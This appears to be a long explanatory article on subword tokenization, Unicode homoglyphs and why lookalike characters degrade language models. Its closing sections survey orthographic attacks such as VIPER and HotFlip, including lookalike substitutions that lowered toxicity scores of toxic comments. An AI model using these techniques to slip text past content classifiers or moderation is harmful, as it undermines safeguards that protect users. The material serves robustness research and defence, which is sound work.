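# Unfamiliar characters as a weakness of tokenized language models, and rendered text as an alternative

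## How a language model takes in written text

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Most well-known ones predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it; others, such as Google's BERT of 2018, fill in blanked-out pieces. Both kinds compute with numbers, so text must first be converted into numbers. In nearly all current models, a program called a tokenizer does this by cutting the text into units from a fixed list (the vocabulary) and giving each unit a number. The units, or tokens, are mostly words and pieces of words, so they are often called "subword tokens".

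This conversion works well enough on ordinary text that few users notice it. A model may have problems, however, with text that looks ordinary to a person but contains unusual characters, such as an English word with one letter from the Russian alphabet. It is easier to see why by following the conversion step by step, starting with what a computer stores when someone types a letter.

### Characters, code points, bytes and glyphs

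Most software today stores text according to Unicode, a standard maintained by the non-profit Unicode Consortium. Its basic unit is the character, an abstraction such as the small Latin letter a in any font or size. Unicode gives every character a number, its code point, usually written in hexadecimal (base 16) after the prefix "U+". Latin a is U+0061, or 97 in decimal. The standard has room for 1,114,112 code points, most of which are still free. Version 18.0, released in September 2026, brought the number of encoded characters to 172,808, according to the Unicode Consortium's blog post *ICU 79 Released* (2026).

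A code point is a number, and a computer needs a rule for storing it. The most common rule on the web is UTF-8, which represents each character as one to four bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, written here as two hexadecimal digits. Unaccented English letters, digits and basic punctuation take one byte, with the same value as the code point, so Latin a is the byte 61. Letters of many other alphabets take two. The Cyrillic letter а has the code point U+0430, which is 10000110000 in binary. UTF-8 splits those eleven digits into 10000 and 110000, then puts the marker 110 before the first group and 10 before the second. The result is 11010000 10110000, or the bytes D0 B0. Hindi, Thai and most Chinese characters need three bytes each.

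The screen shows glyphs, the shapes that a font supplies for characters. Unicode leaves glyphs to font makers, and characters and glyphs do not always correspond one to one. An Arabic letter changes its glyph with its position in the word, and some fonts draw f and i as one joined shape. Several characters can also make up what a reader sees as one letter. The lecture slides *Translation and Language Modeling with Pixels* (Salesky, 2024) give the example of "Café" with its accent stored as a separate character. A reader sees four letters, but the word has five code points and takes up six bytes.

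Different characters can also share a shape. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the Unicode standard, gives letters of different scripts separate characters even when they look identical, as with Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek omicron. Older national encodings already distinguished these three letters, and Unicode had to allow exact conversion to and from those encodings. Merging lookalikes would also cause problems when converting text to lower case. Three capital letters look like the same D with a bar through it, but each has a different small letter, so if they were merged, a program could not tell which small letter to produce.

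Characters of this kind are homoglyphs. The pair that serves as the standard example is this one:

| | Latin a | Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Code point | U+0061 | U+0430 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 61 | D0 B0 |
| Shape in most fonts | a | а |

Salesky shows two dozen characters that a reader could take for a form of the letter a, including a Greek alpha, a symbol from the programming language APL and many mathematical letters in bold, italic and Gothic styles.

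### Cutting text into tokens

Earlier neural models mostly processed text as whole words. A translation system of around 2015 had a vocabulary of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words and replaced any other input word with a single "unknown" placeholder. This worked poorly for languages like German, which form new compounds freely. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) found that, of 100 rare words from their German training data, 56 were compounds and 21 were names. A competent translator can usually work out such words from their parts, so the paper proposed giving the network those parts.

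The paper adapted byte-pair encoding (BPE), a data-compression method that Philip Gage published in 1994, to find them. The program starts with a list of the words in a training text and their frequencies. It splits every word into characters and adds an end-of-word marker, here a raised dot. It then counts all pairs of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, records this merge, and counts again. It never joins symbols across a word boundary, and it stops after the number of merges the designer has chosen. The final vocabulary consists of the starting symbols plus one new symbol per merge.

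The toy corpus in the paper's sample code is small enough to work through by hand. It contains "low" 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. These words use ten different letters, which with the marker make eleven starting symbols. In the first count, the pair e s occurs 9 times (6 in "newest" and 3 in "widest"), as do s t and t ·. The pair w e occurs 8 times, and l o and o w occur 7 times each. The sample code breaks ties by choosing the pair it counted first, which is e s.

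| Merge | Pair | Count | New symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

Pairs have to be counted again after each merge because merging one pair can change the counts of others. For example, the pair w e, a close runner-up at first, drops from 8 to 2 after the first merge because the second e of "newest" now belongs to the symbol es.

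The word "lowest" does not appear in the corpus. To tokenize it, the tokenizer splits it into l o w e s t · and applies the recorded merges in the order it learned them. The first three produce est· and the last two produce low, leaving two tokens, low and est·. An English speaker would divide the word in the same place. But the algorithm uses counts, not grammatical rules, and it divides some other words in ways that make no linguistic sense.

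In translation from English, subword units beat a system that looked up rare words in a dictionary by up to 1.1 BLEU points for German and 1.3 for Russian. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a 100-point scale. The gains were modest, but the method was also simpler, and it spread quickly. *Between words and characters*, a history of tokenization by Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues (2021), describes subword units as customary in many if not most models by then. One variant, which OpenAI's GPT-2 made well known, runs the same procedure on UTF-8 bytes instead of characters, so 256 starting symbols are enough to represent any text.

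WordPiece and Unigram are also common. WordPiece, used in BERT, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it ranks pairs by how much a merge would raise the probability that a simple language model assigns to the training text. A common simplified score divides the count of a pair by the product of the counts of its two parts. In the toy corpus, the pair i d ranks first with 3/(3 × 3), or about 0.33, because those letters never occur apart, while e s scores 9/(17 × 9), or about 0.06. Unigram, which Taku Kudo proposed in 2018, starts with a large set of candidate units, estimates a probability for each, and repeatedly discards those whose removal least lowers the probability of the training text. It splits a new word into the sequence of units whose probabilities have the highest product.

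All three produce a fixed list of strings and work on the characters or bytes in the file, without using a font.

### The embedding table

The tokenizer outputs a list of whole numbers. If the eleven starting symbols of the toy corpus are numbered 1 to 11 and the five merged symbols 12 to 16, "lowest" becomes 16, 14. The numbers are only labels, so the closeness of 14 to 16 has no meaning.

The network first replaces each label with a vector, a list of numbers it can calculate with. It stores these vectors, called embeddings, in a table with V rows and d columns, where V is the size of the vocabulary and d is the width of the vectors. For token number 16, the network just looks up row 16. In practice, the table is large. One of Sennrich and colleagues' models had an input vocabulary of 60,000 units and vectors of width 620, so its table held 37.2 million numbers.

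Those numbers usually start out random. During training, the network predicts tokens, measures its error and slightly adjusts the rows it has just used. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar rows, as "Monday" and "Tuesday" do. The shape of a letter plays no part in this. If someone renumbered the whole vocabulary at random and shuffled the rows to match, the model would compute exactly what it did before. So when Latin a and Cyrillic а each have a token, their rows start out unrelated even though the letters look alike.

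Training can bring them closer, but only through how they are used in text. If people often typed the Cyrillic letter inside English words, the model could learn from those words in its training text to treat the two letters alike. It is usually unknown how much such text a given model was trained on, and designers have sometimes reduced it on purpose. Sennrich and colleagues left infrequent units out of their network's vocabulary to reduce noise, and they name characters from foreign alphabets as one source of that noise.

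### Predictions and perplexity

A model that predicts tokens ends with an output layer about the same size as its input layer. For each position, the network produces a final vector of width d. The output layer multiplies this vector by a second table of V rows, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

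Researchers commonly summarise the quality of such predictions by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N )

If a model gives the first token of a two-token text a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.693 and 2.079. Their average is 1.386, and the exponential of that is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

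Perplexity is a per-token average, so it is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers. In the example, the whole text has a probability of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. A second model might give the text the same probability but split it into four tokens, each with probability 1/2. Its perplexity would be 2, half the first model's, even though both models predicted the text equally well.

### Why the vocabulary is finite

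A vocabulary with a token for every word and every character of every language would spare designers a good deal of trouble. The obstacle is that each extra entry adds a row to the embedding table and another to the output layer, and the model has to compute a score for it at every prediction. (Some models share one table between the two ends, which saves the storage but not the computation.)

Salesky gives the example of MaLA-500, which extends the smallest version of LLaMA 2, a model Meta released in 2023, to several hundred languages. The extension increased the vocabulary from 32,000 to 260,000 tokens and the parameters (the network's adjustable numbers) from about 7 billion to 8.6 billion. Each token's vector has 4,096 numbers, so the 228,000 new tokens need about 0.93 billion parameters at the input and as many again at the output, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. The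 share can be larger in small models, and embeddings made up a third of the parameters of one translation model that Salesky used for comparison. The parameters for rare tokens are also of little use, because training seldom updates them and they stay close to their random starting values.

The drawback of a small vocabulary is that it makes sequences longer. "Lowest" is one unit in a vocabulary of words, two in the toy BPE vocabulary and six in a vocabulary of letters. Longer sequences take more computation. In a Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, computation grows faster than length because the standard form compares every position with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the number of comparisons. The network also has to carry information across greater distances. With a vocabulary of bytes, these problems are considerably worse for scripts that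 need three bytes per character than for English.

Designers have handled this trade-off very differently. ByT5, a Google model that works on bytes, needs 256 vocabulary entries for text, while BERT has about 30,000 and XLM-R, a multilingual model from Meta, has about 250,000. Unicode 18.0 contains 172,808 characters, so BERT's vocabulary could not hold a token for each one. XLM-R's could, but that would leave only about 77,000 entries for all the words and word pieces of the hundred languages it covers. In practice, strings are chosen by their frequency in the training text, so a character that hardly ever occurs there can easily be left out.

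### What the tokenizer reads and what a person reads

The difference between stored text and visible text also causes problems for other software. Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, ran a short sentence containing emojis and homoglyphs through three programs that linguists use to count words. A human reader would count eight words, but one program counted nine and the other two counted thirteen.

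If a Cyrillic о (U+043E) replaces the Latin o (U+006F) in the earlier example "lowest", the word looks the same in most fonts, but the tokenizer splits it differently. The fourth merge in the toy list joins l to the Latin o. The altered word doesn't contain that pair, so neither lo nor low can form. The tokenizer still produces est·, but it leaves l, о and w as single characters, and the toy vocabulary doesn't include the Cyrillic о. The network therefore never receives the row it has learned for low.

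People don't notice the change in the altered word because they read the shapes of letters, but a tokenizer processes their code points, which are different. Some researchers have tried to make the tokenizer's input more tolerant of such changes, and others have removed the tokenizer and given the model an image of the text.

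## What happens when a character is unfamiliar

Because "day" is so common, English tokenizers normally have a single token for it. If someone types it with a Cyrillic а, as "dаy", it no longer matches that token. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) includes this change in its example of a sentence that people can still read but language models have trouble with.

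Tokenizers differ in what they pass to the network when text isn't on their list. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) describes three options: the program can stop with an error, drop the part it cannot represent, or replace it with something else. Replacement is by far the most common. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 published tokenizers. It reports that twelve represent unknown characters as bytes, the tokenizer of mBERT (multilingual BERT) substitutes a special token, and only TokenMonster drops them.

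### The unknown token

BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, finds the longest token that matches the beginning of a word, removes that part, and repeats the search on the rest. Tokens that continue a word have the prefix ##. The word "day" is a token, so the search ends at once. In "dаy", the middle letter is a Cyrillic а. Neither the whole word nor its first two letters are a token, so the tokenizer takes d alone. It has no token ##аy either, so it splits the rest into ##а and ##y. The English version of BERT has tokens for the basic Cyrillic letters, presumably because English Wikipedia, which supplied much of its training text, often gives Russian names in the original spelling.

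A rarer lookalike has a much worse effect. BERT's list doesn't include ⍺ (U+237A), the lookalike from the programming language APL. In "d⍺y", the tokenizer takes d but finds no token that matches the beginning of what remains. It then discards the whole word, including the d, and outputs one token that stands for anything unknown. The words "m⍺n" and "c⍺t" become the same token, so the network receives the same vector for all three.

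A tokenizer can also replace a correctly spelled word with the unknown token. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish "ineğin" ("the cow's") in mBERT. The tokenizer splits the misspelling "inekin" into "in" and "##ekin", so the network gets more information about the wrong spelling than about the right one.

### Byte fallback

With byte fallback, a tokenizer has 256 extra tokens, one for each possible byte, and uses them only for characters missing from its ordinary list. Meta's LLaMA works this way.

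Suppose the designers built the list from English text alone and it does not include Cyrillic а. The tokenizer then turns "dаy" into four tokens: d, D0, B0 and y. The APL symbol needs three bytes, so "d⍺y" becomes d, E2, 8D, BA and y. A program can convert either sequence back into exactly the text the user typed.

The drawback is that the model can also produce these byte tokens, and not every series of bytes is valid text. D0 opens a two-byte character and needs a byte between 80 and BF after it, but nothing prevents the model from generating y next. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with a token that isn't valid UTF-8 can generate invalid text, because that token alone is an invalid sequence. Software usually displays invalid bytes as a replacement character, a question mark in a black diamond.

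Valid output can also display incorrectly, because chat programs often show tokens as soon as the model produces them. If a program converts D0 to text before B0 has arrived, the user sees two replacement characters instead of the а that the two bytes encode together. A user reported this bug in Hugging Face's program for running language models, and it later appeared in vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang.

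### Byte-level byte-pair encoding

In GPT-2 and many later models, the merges start from bytes. The word "day" consists of the bytes 64 61 79, which the merges combine into one token. With the Cyrillic letter, "dаy" is 64 D0 B0 79. Every merge that leads to "day" requires the byte 61, so none applies. GPT-2 does have a merge for D0 and B0, since the pair is common in Cyrillic text, so the result is three tokens: d, а and y.

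| Tokenizer | day | with Cyrillic а | with APL ⍺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (English BERT) | day | d, ##а, ##y | unknown token |
| Byte fallback, neither lookalike on the list | day | d, D0, B0, y | d, E2, 8D, BA, y |
| Byte-level BPE (GPT-2) | day | d, а, y | d, one to three tokens for ⍺, y |
| Single bytes (ByT5) | 64, 61, 79 | 64, D0, B0, 79 | 64, E2, 8D, BA, 79 |

The same letter can end up in different tokens depending on its neighbours. Firestone and colleagues show that the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models splits the Serbian words "Град градила" ("The city was built") into Г, рад, г with the space before it, рад, and ила. All three а's are inside longer tokens. The Cyrillic а in "dаy" cannot join such a token because it is between two Latin letters. Even a network trained on plenty of Cyrillic text may therefore have learned about the letter mostly through the vectors of longer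 tokens, which are not used for "dаy".

Merges can also stop partway through a character. OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer, which GPT-4 uses, splits the first letter of the *Rigveda*, अ, into two tokens, E0 A4 and 85, neither of which is a character by itself.

### Where the damage comes from

An unfamiliar character can do harm in four ways, and a tokenizer may prevent some of them without preventing the others.

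The most obvious problem is loss of information, which occurs when a tokenizer drops unknown characters or replaces them with the unknown token. The network then has to guess the missing word from its context. This is feasible in a proverb like "An apple a day keeps the doctor away", but hardly in a sentence where "day", "man" or "cat" would fit equally well. Tokenizers that use bytes avoid this problem entirely.

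They do so by making the sequence longer. "Day" grows from one token to three or four with the Cyrillic letter and to as many as five with the APL symbol. A tokenizer's fertility is the average number of tokens it produces per word in ordinary text. For English, Altıntaş and colleagues measured 1.15 for mBERT, 1.30 for GPT-2 and 4.40 for ByT5. Higher fertility requires more computation, and the network also has to do more to represent each word. It can look up "day" in its embedding table, but it has to combine d, а and y over several positions, which it may never have had to do for such a common word.

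The pieces may also have vectors that training has hardly changed. In the toy corpus of the previous section, the merges produced the tokens es, est, est·, lo and low. But every es in that corpus is part of est, every est ends a word, and every lo is part of low, so of these five, only est· and low remain in the text after all the merges. The tokens es, est and lo stay on the list but never occur, so a network trained on this text would leave their vectors at their random starting values. Now suppose someone writes "newest" with a mathematical letter that looks like t. The tokenizer still merges e and s, but the next merge fails because the Latin t is missing. The network then receives the untrained vector for es, even though e and s are ordinary Latin letters.

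Some byte tokens also go unused. According to the table of valid sequences in Firestone and colleagues, 13 of the 256 byte values never occur in UTF-8. A tokenizer with byte fallback also has an ordinary token for the letter "a", so it does not need the byte token for the same letter, 0x61.

In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo developed a method for finding such undertrained tokens. The title alludes to "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that had its own token in GPT-2's vocabulary and that some OpenAI models could not repeat when asked. Land and Bartolo first check the tokenizer for tokens it can never output. They then look for suspicious vectors in the model, such as unusually short input vectors or output vectors close to those of tokens known to be unused. Finally, they prompt the model to repeat each suspect token and count it as undertrained if the model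 never gives it more than a very low probability. They found undertrained tokens in a wide range of models.

Eugene Jang and colleagues later examined tokens that end in the middle of a character, like E0 A4. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024), they paired these tokens to form whole characters, using combinations that models would rarely have encountered. Models often failed to handle phrases built this way, but did much better when the researchers split the same phrases into different tokens. Since the characters were the same, the tokens must have caused the failures.

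The last kind of harm remains even if the tokenizer has a single, well-trained token for the unfamiliar character. A model trained on a lot of Russian text has a good vector for Cyrillic а, but that vector reflects how the letter is used in Russian, not its resemblance to Latin a.

### The out-of-vocabulary explanation

Yang and colleagues attribute the weakness primarily to "the out-of-vocabulary issue inherent in subword tokenizers and their embeddings". Strictly, text is out-of-vocabulary when the tokenizer's list cannot represent it. This is true of the APL symbol in BERT, but a tokenizer with all 256 bytes on its list can represent any text. Yang and colleagues used a LLaMA tokenizer, retrained on English text with a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens. LLaMA's tokenizer normally falls back on bytes, and they don't mention switching this off. For such a tokenizer, the claim only makes sense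 if it is read more loosely, to mean that unusual characters break words into many rare pieces.

In their experiment, replacing each character with a probability of 10% raised the perplexity of their ordinary text model from 269 to 18,581. The cause is unclear because each replacement changes the letter, the number of tokens and the rarity of the tokens at once. The comparison with their image-based model doesn't separate these effects either. According to the paper's limitations section, they tested that model as if the altered text had kept the token boundaries of the original. This gave it an advantage in segmentation as well as a different kind of input.

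If a lack of vocabulary were the main cause, models with larger and more multilingual vocabularies should cope better with altered text, and the way a tokenizer splits a text should matter little as long as all the characters are familiar. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on these predictions.

### Fourteen tokenizers compared

Published models differ in so many respects that it is hard to tell what their tokenizers contribute. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models with the same architecture and the same mix of training data, but each with a different tokenizer. Each model has about one billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained on about 100 billion tokens. English made up 40 billion of these, and Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi made up 15 billion each. If two tokenizers shared a token, their models started with the same vector for it.

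The test uses easy multiple-choice questions, such as completing "The capital of France is". The researchers deliberately chose questions that most of the models could answer. Native speakers then altered them in ways that might occur in practice, including typing errors, missing or added accents, lookalike letters, romanized spelling and decorative Unicode letters. The complete set has 4,941 items. For each model, the researchers calculated the relative drop in accuracy:

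relative drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that answers 80% of the original questions and 60% of the altered ones has a drop of 0.25. The last column of the following table is calculated here from the two columns before it. It is a rough estimate because the two averages weight the types of question differently.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Original accuracy | Average drop | Estimated altered accuracy |
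|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| XGLM | 256,008 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 | 151,646 | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

TokenMonster had the smallest drop of the 14, even though its vocabulary is small and comes entirely from English text. It uses an average of 7.74 tokens per Farsi word, compared with 1.36 for XGLM, a multilingual tokenizer from Meta. However, the network behind it was trained on all five languages, including Farsi. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that the advantage comes from consistency. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, but TokenMonster treats the two alike, so the network has fewer versions of the same word to learn.

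The result is less impressive than it sounds, because TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on the original questions and so had fewer correct answers to lose. By the rough estimate above, it answered about as many altered questions correctly as the models with GPT-2's and Llama's tokenizers. So the experiment doesn't show that a small English vocabulary makes a model better at reading altered text. But it doesn't seem to make the model much worse either, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that vocabulary coverage matters most.

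The other 13 tokenizers differ too little to rank with much confidence. Their average drops are all between 0.22 and 0.27. When the researchers trained the Llama version three times from different random starting values, they got 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, a spread that covers more than half of that range. Fertility did not correlate significantly with performance on the test. This is some evidence against fragmentation as an explanation, but fertility measures how a tokenizer splits ordinary text, not how many extra pieces an alteration causes.

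When the test replaced letters in English questions with homoglyphs, the average drop was only 0.11. Aya, with a vocabulary of 255,029 tokens, had the largest drop, 0.28, and Phi-3, with 32,064, had one of the two smallest, 0.03. ByT5 dropped by 0.06. Even mBERT, the only one of the 14 models that can replace a whole word with the unknown token, did slightly better than average, with a drop of 0.08. These numbers are uncertain because the 1,180 English items cover 42 types of alteration, or about 28 items each, so a single question can change a result by about 0.04. Still, the results show no sign that large vocabularies helped.

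Decorative letters caused much larger drops. The researchers rewrote questions or answers in full-width, script, circled and similar characters, which people can read without much effort. Thirteen of the models had average drops between 0.58 and 0.67. One of these was ByT5, with 0.58, even though it works on single bytes and so never encounters anything outside its vocabulary. The exception was XGLM, with 0.09. Its tokenizer first converts such characters to ordinary letters, so the network receives nearly the same tokens as before. Being able to represent the unusual characters helped the other models little, because they didn't connect these characters with the letters they resemble.

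ByT5 did well in other parts of the test. Its drop for spelling and grammar errors in English was 0.04, the smallest of any model, and it tied for the smallest drop, 0.18, for noise such as typing errors across all five languages. A typing error changes only a few bytes, but it can change all the tokens a subword tokenizer produces for a word. However, invisible zero-width characters in Farsi text led to a drop of 0.32, one of the worst results. Two newer kinds of byte-based model, the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo, were not as robust overall. They group bytes into longer units by rules learned from data, which may bring back some of the problems of a tokenizer, but they were also trained differently from ByT5.

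Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizer design matters more than model size or training length. In their controlled comparison, models with the Llama tokenizer and 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters had drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. However, their results for commercially developed models suggest that this conclusion understates the effect of training. Google's released Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters had a drop of 0.17, while the study's own model with the same tokenizer, trained on about one-twentieth as many tokens, had a drop of 0.26. For Qwen3 the figures were 0.11 and 0.26, although that released model is also several times larger. The data and training methods differ as well, but a model can probably learn to cope with many alterations if it has seen enough of them.

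### The same letters in different pieces

The second study leaves every character as it is and changes only where the text is cut into tokens. The word "day" can be cut after the first letter, the second, both or neither, which gives four possible divisions: d + ay, da + y, d + a + y and day. A word of n letters has 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions, or 512 for a word of ten letters, if the vocabulary includes all the pieces. The tokenizer always produces the same division, called the canonical tokenization, so the network is rarely trained on the others.

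In Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, the researchers gave three models text with unusual cuts in 27 languages. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, school mathematics and four kinds of multiple-choice test. They either drew a division at random from all the possible ones or cut the text into single characters. They did this to the entire prompt except the system instructions and special tokens. The figures are average relative drops in performance:

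| Model | Random division | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Since all the characters were familiar, this damage can only come from the way the text was divided. Longer token sequences could explain part of it, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one of the tests using divisions with token counts within 5% of the canonical count. Most of the drop remained, so unfamiliar pieces seem to be a problem in themselves.

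This supports the looser version of Yang and colleagues' explanation, since a foreign letter also makes the tokenizer split a word in unfamiliar places. But the effect was much weaker in English than in many other languages. Qwen3's accuracy on English science questions stayed close to normal even when the text was split almost entirely into single characters, while Llama's performance dropped markedly in German, French and Portuguese. Ghosh and Jyothi's results agree with Zheng and colleagues' 2025 finding that models trained to follow instructions handle unusual divisions of English text well.

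Even in English, models were less likely to answer a question correctly after the change if its words were normally split into more tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi used a logistic regression to predict whether a model would answer correctly after the change, controlling for whether it had answered correctly before. The coefficient for tokens per word in the normal division was −1.11, so one additional token per word multiplied the odds of a correct answer by e⁻¹·¹¹, or about 0.33. English questions rarely differ by that much, and a more realistic increase of 0.1 would lower the odds by about 10%.

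The researchers also tried to make Qwen3 less sensitive by fine-tuning it on English questions, each divided into tokens in up to 30 different ways. Its average accuracy across all the languages on text divided into single characters rose from 66.0% to 69.2%, but training on 30 identical copies of each question with the normal division alone raised it to 67.9%. Accuracy on normally divided text improved too, so the relative drop only fell from 16.0% to 15.5%. The researchers call the method effective, but that describes its effect on accuracy much better than its effect on sensitivity.

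For an English word like "dаy", spelled with a Cyrillic а, the most informative comparison would be between the tokens d, а, y and the same tokens with a Latin a. Both versions have three tokens and lose no information, so only the letter differs. The results for English suggest that a large current model would have little difficulty with the Latin version. If it fails on the Cyrillic one, the likely reason is that the vector for а is poorly trained next to Latin letters or has no connection to Latin a. Fragmentation may matter more in languages other than English and in small models like the one that Yang and colleagues trained for five hours on a single graphics processor. But ByT5's trouble with decorative letters shows that unfamiliar characters can badly mislead a model even when none are out of vocabulary.

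## How orthographic attacks work and how much damage they do

An orthographic attack changes the characters of a text in a way that leaves a person's reading of it intact but makes a model err. If x is the original text and x′ the altered one, the attacker needs

reading(x′) = reading(x) and output(x′) ≠ output(x)

A program can check the second condition, but checking the first requires human readers, and many studies assume that it holds. This matters because a model's wrong answer proves little if people can't read the altered sentence either.

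Replacing a letter with a lookalike, such as the Cyrillic а in "dаy", doesn't change how a word looks, and neither does inserting an invisible character, such as a zero-width space, between two letters. Misspellings like "dya" and phonetic spellings like "nite" are visible, but people can still read them because they know the language. Rendering the text as an image would therefore hide only the first two kinds of change.

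The attacker also needs a way to choose the changes. The simplest is to replace each eligible character at random with a fixed probability, called the attack ratio. This measures the model's average performance under attack. A more determined attacker searches for the most damaging changes. *HotFlip* (2018), by Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues, does this using the model's gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each part of the input. Calculating them requires access to the model's internals. Other searches need only the model's outputs. They try many versions of a text and keep the most harmful.

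A search can succeed against a model that does well on average. If each random alteration has an independent 10% chance of causing an error, the probability that at least one of 20 alterations causes an error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A search's success rate is therefore a poor measure of how often a model fails on randomly altered text.

Attack ratios are also hard to compare because some count letters and others count words. If a program replaces each letter with probability p, a word of n letters stays intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a ratio of 10%, about 41% of five-letter words change, and at 40%, about 92% do. Some researchers instead alter one letter in each of 10% of the words, which changes only 2% of the letters if words average five letters.

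### VIPER

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, automated random replacement with a program called VIPER, short for "visual perturber". VIPER decides separately for each character whether to replace it, and picks the replacement from up to 20 near neighbours in a "character space", which determines which characters count as similar. The researchers built three such spaces from the first 30,000 Unicode characters. VIPER needs no information about the model under attack.

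The image-based space represents each character as a picture of 24 × 24 pixels, with the rows joined into a vector of 576 numbers. A character's neighbours are the characters with the most similar vectors. This method finds real lookalikes, but it can also replace one letter with another, such as h with b.

The description-based space uses the official names of characters. The neighbours of a, whose name is LATIN SMALL LETTER A, are all characters whose names refer to a small letter A, such as à. Neighbours usually look similar, but the Cyrillic и is a neighbour of i because its name also contains SMALL LETTER I. Of the 20 neighbours each method gives a character, only four or five are the same.

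The simple space has one replacement for each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters: the same letter with a diacritic, such as ĉ for c. Readers can see the added mark, so these aren't strictly homoglyphs. Eger and colleagues point out that identical-looking letters, such as Cyrillic а, would have made the attack even less noticeable.

To check whether people could still read the results, they also asked six people with native or near-native English to write down the original sentences, using 60 to 120 sentences for each setting. Even when VIPER replaced characters with a probability of 80%, the participants got at least 93% of the characters right in every space. With the simple space, they reproduced 75% of the sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered sentences, where the errors were ordinary copying mistakes. But the participants knew they had to decode the text,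 and someone skimming a web page might give up sooner.

The researchers attacked the models using only the description-based and simple spaces. They left out the image-based space because its replacements were harder for people to read and one of the paper's own countermeasures relied on the same image vectors. The models had to convert spelling to pronunciation, label words with their parts of speech, group words into phrases, and recognise toxic comments. The pronunciation model lost 40% of its score at an attack ratio of 10%. Three part-of-speech taggers fell below 60% of their normal accuracy at a ratio of 40%. The largest drop in any test was 82%.

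Toxic-comment classification seemed the most robust, losing 30% only at a ratio of 90%. This is partly because its measure gives 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, so a classifier could lose all its ability and still keep at least half its score.

The simple and description-based replacements did nearly the same damage to the models, although people found the simple ones much easier to read. The paper's own phrase-grouping model worked from single characters and had a vector for each of the 30,000, so missing vocabulary can't explain the result there. But its training had given those vectors almost no information about shape. The nearest neighbours of the vector for A were mostly Chinese characters, apparently at random.

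These networks were small by current standards, so the size of the drops is now mainly of historical interest. The paper's finding that an attack's effect depends on which words it alters has held up better. At a ratio of 10%, VIPER lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments, and in 55% of those cases it had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive words.

### Lists of lookalikes and searches for the worst case

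VIPER covers only visual changes. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) built a benchmark with nine kinds of character-level attack, including visual and phonetic ones. They argued that such changes are more realistic on social media than the paraphrases used in most earlier research. RoBERTa, Facebook's improved version of BERT and a standard choice at the time, failed on these attacks.

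Researchers who want stricter lookalikes can use the public list in the Unicode Consortium's Technical Standard 39, *Unicode Security Mechanisms*, which is maintained mainly to help software detect imitations of names and web addresses. The standard assigns a common representative to characters that look alike. Replacing every character of a string by its representative gives the string's "skeleton", and two strings are confusable if they have the same skeleton. For example, "day" is confusable with "dаy", which contains a Cyrillic а. A representative can also consist of several characters, since m looks much like r followed by n. The letters c and ĉ have different skeletons, so VIPER's simple replacements would not count as confusable.

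Many substitutions are possible. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), a paper on watermarks hidden in lookalike and invisible characters, counts 2,245 skeleton classes in its snapshot of confusable characters. These classes yield 36,066 pairs of lookalikes from different scripts. Another 1,207 code points resemble only sequences of several characters.

Characters can be confusable without being equivalent. Di Cristofaro explains that Unicode defines two kinds of equivalence, which programs can use to convert text to a uniform form. Canonical equivalents should always look and behave the same, like é stored as one character or as e plus an accent. Compatibility equivalents share an abstract meaning but can look different, like an ordinary a and a bold mathematical one. Latin a and Cyrillic а are not equivalent in either sense, so this conversion leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged.

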